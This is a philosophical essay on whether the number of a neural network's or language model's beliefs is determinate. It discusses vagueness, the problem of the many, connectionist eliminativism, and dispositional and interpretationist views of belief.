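Even the bounds "at least three" and "at most five" may be vague, because they depend on which cases count as borderline, and that may itself be unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of twilight. Twilight is the borderline between day and night, but it is just as unclear when twilight begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine thinks most, and perhaps all, vague words in natural languages have it.

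Suppose one of the three clear beliefs has a strength of 0.8, and a sixth feature, which seemed clearly inactive, has a strength of 0.2. If it is unclear whether 0.8 is clearly enough, it is also unclear whether a cutoff of 0.85 is acceptable, and that cutoff would leave the network with only two beliefs. Similarly, a cutoff of 0.15 would give it six. "At least three" and "at most five" are then true on every clearly acceptable cutoff, but false on some cutoffs whose acceptability is borderline.

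In this example, wider limits solve the problem. If the other two clear beliefs are at full strength and every remaining feature is close to zero, "at least two and at most six" is safe. But in a network with thousands of features of every strength, small changes in the cutoff could move the limits by hundreds, and the safe limits might be too wide to be useful.

Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, consider higher-order vagueness an illusion. Critics cite as evidence that ordinary speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline", as they avoid repeating "million", because the result is confusing, though meaningful. If the critics are right, the limits of three and five stay sharp.

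### A vague count without vague existence

It might seem that a vague number of beliefs would make it vague what exists. Sider argues that existence can't be vague. His argument uses the fact that, for any whole number n, a sentence containing only logical symbols can express that exactly n things exist. For two things, the sentence is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\bigl(x \neq y \wedge \forall z\,(z = x \vee z = y)\bigr)$$

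In words, there is an x and a different y, and everything is one or the other. If it were vague how many things exist, one of these logical symbols would have to be vague.

Sider thinks none of them is vague, including "there is" when it covers absolutely everything. To explain why "bald" is vague, we can describe several sets of people, each with a slightly different maximum number of hairs, and note that a borderline person belongs to some sets but not others. To explain vagueness in "there is" the same way, we would have to identify an object that one precise meaning of the phrase covers and another leaves out. But if we say there is such an object, we already assert the existence that was supposed to be vague.

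A count of beliefs needs another symbol. If B means "is a belief of this network", the sentence for exactly two beliefs is

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\bigl(Bx \wedge By \wedge x \neq y \wedge \forall z\,(Bz \rightarrow (z = x \vee z = y))\bigr)$$

Here B can be vague even if all the logical symbols are precise, and Sider agrees that "there is" can be vague when it is restricted to things of some kind. Similarly, a mountain range may have no exact number of mountains because "mountain" is vague, even though it is definite which rocks are there.

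It can be indeterminate how many things fit a description even when it is definite which things exist. For example, Fine stipulates that a whole number is "nice" if it is above 15 and not nice if it is below 13, and leaves the rest open. There are then at least five and at most eight nice numbers from 1 to 20, and no fact determines exactly how many. This doesn't make it vague whether the number 14 exists. Similarly, the "is sarcastic" feature is active at a strength of 0.4 whether or not that activity counts as a belief.

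This answer isn't available to someone who thinks a belief is an additional object that comes into existence when the activity is strong enough. On that view, a borderline belief would make it vague whether the world contains one more thing. Some philosophers think this is possible. Torza (2017), in *Vague Existence*, argues that existence could be vague at every higher order, though not in the ordinary way. *Against 'Against 'Against Vague Existence''* (2018) replies that this could not be vagueness in language. *Metaphysically indeterminate existence* argues that people who locate the indeterminacy in the world have their own answer to Sider. If beliefs are just activity that plays a certain role, their number can be vague whoever is right about vague existence.

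Sider's other argument bears more directly on beliefs. Following Lewis, he holds that a word's meaning depends partly on how people use it and partly on which candidate meanings mark natural divisions in the world. If one candidate fits the word's use well and is far more natural than the rest, it is the word's meaning, and the word has no competing precisifications. In *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence* (2009), Sider later conceded that his two arguments were less independent than they had seemed.

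By the same reasoning, "belief" could turn out to be precise if researchers found a single, sharply bounded mechanism behind it. Experiments on language models have so far found only weak cutoffs, with a separate one for each feature, and different components can use the same feature differently.

### Many directions for one belief

So far each feature has had a single direction, which in a toy model the weights determine exactly. But suppose several components of a language model write the feature "in French" along slightly different directions, all within one degree of one another. If the network writes along one of these with a coefficient of 1, the readout along any of the others is at least 0.9998. Each direction seems to be an equally good candidate for the vehicle of the belief that the text is in French. If they are all vehicles, the network has many copies of the belief, but if only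 one is, there seems to be no basis for saying which.

This is a version of the problem of the many, which the philosopher Peter Unger introduced in 1980. In Lewis's example, a cloud is a swarm of droplets that thins out at the edges. Many collections of droplets, differing only at the edges, have an equal claim to be the cloud. There is clearly one cloud, but counting all of these collections as clouds gives millions, and counting none of them gives zero. Jones (2010), in *Too Many Cats*, notes that Lewis subtly changed Unger's puzzle by introducing vagueness about the boundaries of objects.

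With a borderline belief such as the "is sarcastic" feature, there is one doubtful candidate, and the question is whether to count it. The French directions pose a different problem, because the belief is clearly present and every direction is a strong candidate for it, so the question is which one to identify it with. This second problem would arise even if the feature were active at full strength and had no interference.

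According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Unger concluded that there are no clouds, while a few other philosophers accept that there are millions. Lewis suggested that in everyday life we count things as one if they are almost identical. That works for directions one degree apart, but less well for W. V. O. Quine's example of a mountain with two peaks that might really be two mountains. There could be one mountain or two, but not three, even though neither peak is almost identical to the other or to the whole. Similarly, if a small dictionary has one feature for French and a larger one splits it into Canadian and European French, counting all three as separate beliefs would count the same activity twice.

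Another proposal is to count only things that don't overlap. A square with two diagonals contains eight triangles, but it is natural to say four, because the four large ones overlap the small ones. This rule fails for features in superposition if any nonzero cosine counts as overlap, because a hundred active features that all overlap slightly would count as one. C. S. Sutton's version ignores minor overlaps, so seven townhouses that share walls are still seven. Two features with a cosine of 0.02 are like neighbouring townhouses, while two directions one degree apart are nearly the same. Neighbouring months on a circle, with a cosine of 0.87, fall in between, and their count may be vague.

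For a supervaluationist, exactly one of the French directions is the belief's vehicle on each precisification. "The network has exactly one belief that the text is in French" is therefore true, although no direction is definitely the vehicle. One objection is that this assumes from the start that only one candidate can count. For clouds, a supervaluationist can reply that the meaning of "cloud" prevents two massively overlapping things from both being clouds. For beliefs, a simpler reply is that all the candidates have the same content, so anyone who counts beliefs by content will get one. The problem of the many can leave the vehicle indeterminate without making the number of beliefs indeterminate.

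### Four reasons a count may be unsettled

A count can also be unsettled for reasons other than vagueness. The table gives an example of each reason and what would settle the count.

| Reason | Example | What would settle the count |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A feature has a strength of 0.4, and the network has no cutoff | Only a decision about how to use "belief" |
| Relativity to a decoder or user | A feature is present for component A but not for component B | Saying which component is meant |
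| Lost information | Two combinations of features give the same activation vector | A record of the earlier computation |
| Ignorance | Nobody knows the right feature directions | Better methods or more research |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes vagueness from ignorance by whether further inquiry could settle the question. A boy may be a borderline case of obesity to people who only look at him, but his mother can calculate his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method would settle whether he is obese. The differing threshold counts in the million-feature example do not show vagueness, because the network had added exactly 100 features to the vector.

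People sometimes give up such questions too early. According to the encyclopedia, many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as having no answer. Similarly, a snake's tail can be traced from the end of the rib cage, but asking where the tail begins seems pointless until someone thinks of this.

Relativity is more like ambiguity than vagueness. "Child" can mean either a person's offspring or someone who is still young, and a speaker can say which they meant. Likewise, a researcher who reports two active features can explain that she meant active for component A. She has no reason to withdraw the report if she learns that the number for component B is different. But if she says that the network believes the letter is sarcastic, and then learns that this is a borderline case, she should become less confident.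 She can't make it a clear case by intending her words that way.

Lost information leaves open which combination of features the network added, so it can affect a count of the features added, but not a count of the features present for a later layer that receives only the activation vector. That layer receives the same vector whichever combination was added.

### Does it matter?

The number of clouds in the sky is vague, but this leads nobody to doubt that clouds exist, and a forecaster can predict rain without counting them. Similarly, a log of a network's thoughts could avoid most of the difficulty by recording how strong each feature is rather than whether it is present. Two researchers could then agree on everything in the log and still disagree about how many of its entries correspond to beliefs.

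An indeterminate count does matter to a theory that needs a definite list of beliefs. Suppose a theory treats a system as having beliefs only if at least 70 percent of them are true. If the three clear beliefs about the letter are true and the two borderline ones are false, the network's accuracy is 100, 75 or 60 percent, depending on whether neither, one or both of the borderline beliefs count. It is therefore indeterminate whether the network meets the standard. If the standard were 50 percent, or if the borderline beliefs were also true, the network would meet it whichever borderline beliefs counted, so the vagueness would not affect the result.

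In practice, it usually matters more which beliefs are borderline than how many. For a delivery drone, it may matter most whether it believes the landing spot is a road. If that belief is borderline, the drone's engineers have to decide what it should do in such cases, and an exact count of its other beliefs would not help them.

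## Must beliefs be separate inner states at all?

Even a vague count of beliefs needs separate things to count. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain no such things. They concluded that if networks of this type turn out to be the best account of human memory, then people have no beliefs, but they thought it too early to tell whether the networks were the best account. Philosophers call the view that people have no beliefs eliminativism about belief, and compare it to the discovery that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, does not exist.

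### What people ordinarily assume about beliefs

According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday explanations of behaviour treat beliefs as having three properties, a combination they call propositional modularity. Beliefs are semantically interpretable, meaning that each has a content, such as that there is a dog nearby. They are causally active, meaning that they produce other beliefs and behaviour. They are also functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one without changing the rest. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

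Their main example is Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He might have reasoned from the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both. People ordinarily assume that one of these happened, even if nobody can find out which.

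It is a slight exaggeration to say that a person can lose one belief and nothing else. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. We ordinarily count these as different beliefs, so it is doubtful that beliefs come and go one at a time even in people.

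### Sixteen propositions and four hidden units

Older models of memory fit these assumptions well. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node for "cats have paws" removes that proposition without changing the others.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network that stores propositions differently. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs coded an animal (dogs, cats or fish) and the other eight coded the property attributed to it, such as "have fur". They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one.

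A network of this design has 68 weights and five biases, and no group of them stores the proposition that dogs have fur. The first input unit, for example, is on for all three animals, so changing any of its weights affects the network's response to all sixteen propositions. Ramsey and his co-authors conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition that dogs have fur played a part in a particular judgment, though one can ask this about Clouseau's belief about the train.

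They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and one more, "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition. Training on a few more or a few fewer propositions would have produced another set of weights. All these networks store the information that dogs have fur, but they share no other feature that can be described in terms of their weights and units.

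It is hard to count the beliefs of even this tiny network. The three animals and seven properties in the original training set can form 21 propositions, and training covered 16 of them. Of the other five, the network correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales". One could say that it had already stored the answer about cats' legs, or that it worked the answer out when asked. If no proposition has its own separate part of the weights, nothing in the weights determines which description is right.

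Eliminativism still doesn't follow directly. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but he didn't show that the planets don't exist. Ramsey and his co-authors say we should conclude that the things an old theory posits don't exist only if those things are deeply different from anything in the new theory, and they accept that this is a judgment call.

### Stored in the weights, active in the vector

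The 1990 argument concerns stored beliefs, which are superposed in the sense that the same weights carry many of them at once. The argument from interference concerns occurrent beliefs and the overlap of feature directions in the activation vector. A network could therefore have separate items in its weights but not in its activations, or the reverse.

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether beliefs might be patterns of activity. When their first network receives "dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and this pattern might be the belief. They objected that a pattern of activity disappears with the input that caused it, while most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. They also objected that a network has only one pattern of activity at a time, although people have many beliefs at once.

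Neither reply rules out treating activity as occurrent belief, which is supposed to come and go. Egan sees no reason to demand a single account of stored and occurrent beliefs. She suggests explaining stored beliefs by the network's connection strengths and learning history, and occurrent beliefs by its current activity. The network may have only one activity pattern at a time, but that pattern may be a sum of many features. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, a hundred features are active in a single activation vector, and a suitable decoder should be able to recover all of them.

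The 1990 network forms a sum of this kind. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs before applying a non-linear operation, so the total input to the hidden layer is one vector for the animal, plus another for the property, plus the biases. "Dogs" contributes the same vector whether the question is about fur or fins. The network therefore has separable parts for the concepts in a question but not for its answer, which depends on how the outputs of all four hidden units combine.

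### Do sparse features restore discreteness?

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might have a hidden system of discrete encoding, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They compared this to a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone looking at the memory could not tell where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system could erase it without changing the others. They thought it was up to their critics to show that networks contain anything similar.

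Sparse features are a good candidate for separate inner states. A feature's direction runs across many units, so a researcher who inspected the units one by one would miss it, but the feature can still be changed almost by itself. If a feature is active with a coefficient of 1 and a researcher subtracts its direction from the activation vector, no other coefficient changes, but every other feature's readout changes by its cosine with the subtracted direction. This interference makes the separation imperfect, though the effect is small for most pairs of features and larger for related ones, such as "December" and "Christmas" in the word-list networks.

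The experiments already described fit this picture. When researchers changed one tile on the represented Othello board, or replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the network's behaviour changed to match. That is close to what functional discreteness requires, though the second experiment replaced concepts rather than beliefs, and the researchers didn't check every other feature for side effects in either experiment.

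The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary and the penalty used in training, so some of their discreteness may come from the method. Finding separate features in the activation vector also doesn't mean that stored beliefs have separate places in the weights. The tiny language model from the experiments on interference weights had far more connections between tokens than parameters, so most connections can't have their own parameter. The beliefs a network is using could be discrete even if its stored beliefs are as mixed together as Ramsey and his co-authors supposed.

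### Which belief did the work?

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that a belief can be a cause without being a separate part of the network. On his test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause of the call.

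Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that Clark's test fails in a common kind of case, where a person has another belief that could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reasoned only from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train was then not a cause, even though we supposed it was the only one.

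If Clouseau's beliefs were active features, there would be a better test. Let h be the readout for "the hotel is closed" and t the readout for "the train is out of service", and suppose that a neuron for "the butler is lying" computes

$$\text{ReLU}(h + t - 0.5)$$

| Beliefs in use | h | t | Output | Output after removing the train feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hotel only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
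| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row the hotel feature has a coefficient of zero, so it contributed nothing, regardless of what Clouseau would have remembered a moment later. In the last row each feature contributed 1 to the sum, but the output stays positive when either is removed, so neither belief would count as a cause under Clark's test.

Interference makes the answer harder to find but doesn't remove it. If other active features raise h to 0.16 in the first row, the output rises to 0.66, but the extra 0.16 comes from those features, and the belief about the hotel still contributes nothing. A real language model would probably build both propositions from parts, and its neurons take in far more than two features. Even so, the question that Ramsey and his co-authors thought senseless for their network can have an answer for features in an activation vector.

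Schwitzgebel calls this kind of question the Problem of Causal Specification and uses it against representationalism. Anyone who says that stored representations govern our inferences has to say which ones governed any particular inference. Ramsey and his co-authors used a similar difficulty to argue that there might be no beliefs. Schwitzgebel instead takes it as a reason to think that having a belief does not consist in having a particular representation.

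### Coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar

In an argument that Egan discusses, Martin Davies looks for discreteness at the level of concepts. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that Oscar is unmarried and that Elmer is unmarried. Davies holds that a thinker must draw both inferences through the same inner mechanism, which operates whenever the thinker uses the concept *bachelor*. On his view, a network without such a mechanism is not a thinker and has no beliefs.

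Paul Smolensky, a theorist of neural networks, located representations in vectors, meaning patterns of activity across many units. But he acknowledged that the vectors for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a family resemblance. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes a more extreme case, Jeffrey Elman's early network for predicting the next word, in which every occurrence of a word had its own representation because the representation included the context.

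Taken strictly, this would mean that no vehicle ever occurs twice, but a family resemblance can be enough for a single mechanism to work. Suppose the three coffee vectors have length one and any two of them have a cosine of 0.64. Each then has a readout of 0.87 along the direction of their average. A later layer that reads along this direction can treat coffee the same way in all three contexts, even though no part of the pattern repeats exactly. Whether the network has one coffee feature or three closely related ones is then the same kind of question as whether to split a French feature into Canadian and European French.

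### Does ordinary psychology assume so much?

Egan finds a gap in the 1990 argument. The network has no separate part for each proposition, but a proposition's representation could be spread across the whole network and still have effects. Ramsey and his co-authors would have to show that distributed representations have no effects, which they do not try to do.

She also denies that something with a distinct role in one science has to be distinct in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics although, she thought, its molecules need not form any unit that matters to biochemistry. Biologists have traced the disease to a single changed letter of DNA, so a better example is the word-processor sentence, which has a distinct role in the program even though it is scattered through the memory.

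On Egan's "minimalist" account, people who explain behaviour by beliefs assume that beliefs are internal causes with contents, but assume nothing about how a brain or computer realises them. Her evidence comes partly from developmental psychology. Children are proficient at explaining behaviour this way by about age six, with no sign that they have views about the mind's architecture. The account does exclude some systems, such as a robot whose limbs and mouth are moved by Martian scientists using remote control. The robot's behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own, however human it looked.

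Clark later went further and denied that people ordinarily treat beliefs as straightforward causes. He argued that something is a believer if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires, and if it meets two other conditions. It must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept in the past, and it must sometimes have conscious experiences involving its concepts. Stich replied that his cat almost certainly can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet most of his family would insist that it has beliefs. He added that philosophers, himself included, had been making claims about what ordinary people think without doing the empirical work needed to support them.

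On Egan's account, a neural network could have beliefs even if no feature corresponded to any of them. But she grants that beliefs are discrete internal states in something like the sense of propositional modularity, so there should still be some number of them, and her account gives no way to find that number.

Stich himself came to doubt that such arguments could establish eliminativism. Suppose psychologists show that much of what people say about beliefs is false. On one theory of reference, a word refers to nothing if most of the descriptions people associate with it are false, so beliefs don't exist. On another, the word refers to whatever inner states people have been talking about, so beliefs exist and people were wrong about them. Stich concluded that no theory of reference is correct for cases like this, and that "there are no beliefs" is very likely neither true nor false. If so,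 it could be indeterminate whether a network has any beliefs, even when every feature is fully on or fully off.

### Beliefs as dispositions

Dispositionalists think that having a belief is just having enough tendencies to act and feel in certain ways, so they don't look for an inner item that is the belief. Someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet, for example, tends to go to the cabinet when they want a Manhattan, and tends to be disappointed on finding rye there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what is inside his head.

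If this view is right, half-active features can't make a belief half present, because the belief doesn't consist of active features. Interference affects what the network believes only if it changes what the network is disposed to do, so interference that later layers filter out has no effect.

But a strict dispositionalist can't count occurrent beliefs either. Salt is soluble even when dry, and its dissolving is an event that shows its solubility. In the same way, as the encyclopedia explains, a passing thought can show that someone has a belief, but an event may be the wrong kind of thing to be a belief. On this view, there are no active beliefs to count at one layer and one position, only activations and the lasting dispositions they help to explain.

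Dispositions are also hard to assign to individual beliefs. The tendency to answer "no" when asked whether there are nine planets belongs equally to the belief that there are eight and the belief that there are fewer than nine. So one can't count a system's beliefs by dividing its dispositions into separate groups and counting the groups.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions alone leave too much unexplained. In one experiment, people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a deck of cards were faster and made fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions select the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group used a representation containing two negations, which take extra time to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort more slowly, but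 that only restates the result. If the representationalist explanation is right, the structure of representations affects behaviour, and a description that leaves them out is incomplete.

### Beliefs in the eye of an interpreter

Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but ask what an observer would have to assume to make sense of it. Daniel Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use physical laws, as when we predict a diver's path to the water. We can rely on how a thing is designed to work, as when we predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Or we can attribute beliefs and desires to a person and assume that they will act rationally. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes phone calls and stocks up on provisions, we can easily see a pattern in her actions once we assume she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, having the belief is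 just showing such a pattern. He accepts that a sufficiently complicated chess computer would have beliefs too.

Donald Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. To work out what the speaker's sentences mean, the interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires to the speaker at the same time. On his view, a being has beliefs if an interpreter could in principle succeed at this.

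According to the encyclopedia, both philosophers accept that incompatible interpretations may fit a system's behaviour equally well, and that no fact then settles which is correct. The interpretations may also contain different numbers of beliefs. Suppose a delivery drone always flies around a certain park. One interpreter says that it believes the park is dangerous and wants to avoid damage. Another says that it believes the park is closed to drones, believes that trespassers pay a fine, and wants to avoid fines. If both accounts fitted everything the drone would ever do, then on this view there would be no fact about whether it had one belief about the park or two.

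This indeterminacy does not come from borderline cases, since each interpreter's attributions can be completely precise. Better measurements of the drone's network would remove it only if the interpreters agreed to use inner structure to choose between their attributions. A representationalist would look inside the drone for whatever represents danger or fines, whereas Dennett and Davidson require an interpretation to fit only the patterns in behaviour.

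Dennett regards beliefs as real in the way that the equator is real. There is no line on the ground, but it can still be true that a country lies on the equator. The number of lines of latitude that cross Africa depends on how far apart the mapmaker draws them, but this doesn't make the continent's position indeterminate. On Dennett's view, the number of beliefs a network has could similarly depend on how finely we divide them, and that alone would not make what it believes indeterminate.

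### Beliefs as parts of a map

Some representationalists, including David Lewis, have suggested that inner representations are more like maps than lists of sentences. Moving a peak on a map changes its distance from the coast and the direction from it to the oasis at once. In a list of sentences, changing "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "the peak is 20 km north of the river" leaves every other sentence the same until someone works out the consequences.

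This makes it unclear what to count. A map of ten towns needs only twenty numbers, two coordinates for each town, but those numbers fix 45 distances between pairs of towns. They also fix which town is furthest north and which three lie nearly in a line. It is not obvious how many beliefs such a map would contain. The represented board in the Othello experiment is similar. It has 64 squares, and a researcher can change a single tile from black to white, but doing so also changes the score and perhaps who holds the most corners. Someone could count 64 beliefs, one belief about the whole board, or one for every true statement about it.

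A map isn't already divided into propositions, so the count would be just as unclear if all the squares had orthogonal directions and there were no interference. The map view has other problems, such as how one map could hold inconsistent beliefs, or how it could show that there are some lakes to the east without showing how many. In *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel argues against tying belief to any one format, partly because it is unsettled whether the format is language-like, map-like or something else.

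### How many beliefs about the planets?

Counting was in trouble for people long before anyone tried it on language models, as the earlier example of the eight planets showed. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, has a longer version of it. In a passage that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum quote, he asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Does the person believe that the number of planets is

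$$-i^2 e^0 \sqrt{64}$$

which works out at eight? Or that there are eight planets in the gravitational well of the nearest large hydrogen-fusing body, or that Shakespeare probably put the number too low? The series moves by small steps from things the person plainly believes to things that have never crossed their mind.

Representationalists usually count a belief as explicit only if it has its own stored representation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think response times can show which beliefs are stored this way. People who have stored "there are eight planets" but not "there are fewer than 127 planets" should confirm the first more quickly. Someone who lacks a concept that a proposition involves can't confirm the proposition until they acquire the concept.

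They predict only that people will answer faster from stored representations when everything else is similar. They don't claim that speed alone is enough to show that a belief is stored. Recalling the password for a rarely visited website may take longer than judging whether there have been more Bush presidents than atoms in the universe, although nobody has stored that comparison. They also expect response times to vary without forming a perfectly smooth series, because each time depends on how many operations the task needs.

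This is a good answer about people if memory stores propositions separately, but it carries over badly to networks. The 1990 network takes one pass from input to output whether it is judging "dogs have fur", which was in its training set, or "cats have legs", which was not. A language model also applies the same layers to every token, so its response time for a one-word answer reveals little about whether it had to infer the answer. Intervention is a more promising test. If researchers changed a model's stored number of planets from eight to two hundred and it then denied that there were fewer than 127, it had probably been deriving that answer from the stored number. If it still said there were fewer than 127, the answer probably had a separate source.

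Even a successful test would leave out some apparent beliefs. The encyclopedia describes a chess program that almost always tries to bring its queen out early. This policy emerges from many other rules. Nothing in the program represents it, and one can't quickly derive it from anything the program does represent. If a person played this way, we might well say that they believed in getting the queen out early. A representationalist who counts this as a belief is counting a pattern of behaviour, which is close to dispositionalism. Excluding it gives a cleaner count but omits something that people would ordinarily call a belief.

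### Has the problem gone away or moved?

Dispositionalists and interpretationists can reject the first step of the argument from interference, because they don't think beliefs are vehicles (inner states that carry content) that could occur faintly. But the map view still posits vehicles, and the marks on an inner map could be as faint or as mixed together as any other activity.

None of these views gives a definite number of beliefs. For a dispositionalist, the planets series contains endlessly many propositions that a person is to some degree disposed to treat as true. Interpretationists allow rival interpretations with different numbers of beliefs, and a map can be divided into propositions in many ways. It would be easier to argue from these views than from interference that the number of beliefs is indeterminate, but the conclusion would then apply to people as much as to neural networks,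 including networks with perfectly orthogonal features.

A modest substitute for the number of a system's beliefs is the number of propositions on a given list that it is disposed to treat as true. For the 1990 network, the list could be the 21 propositions about dogs, cats and fish, and the total would be the number with an output above one half. That total is definite unless an output falls very close to the cutoff, and finding it requires no view about what the four hidden units do. But the total depends on the list. If someone added "animals with fins have no fur", the total might rise by one, or the network might have no way to take the proposition as input.
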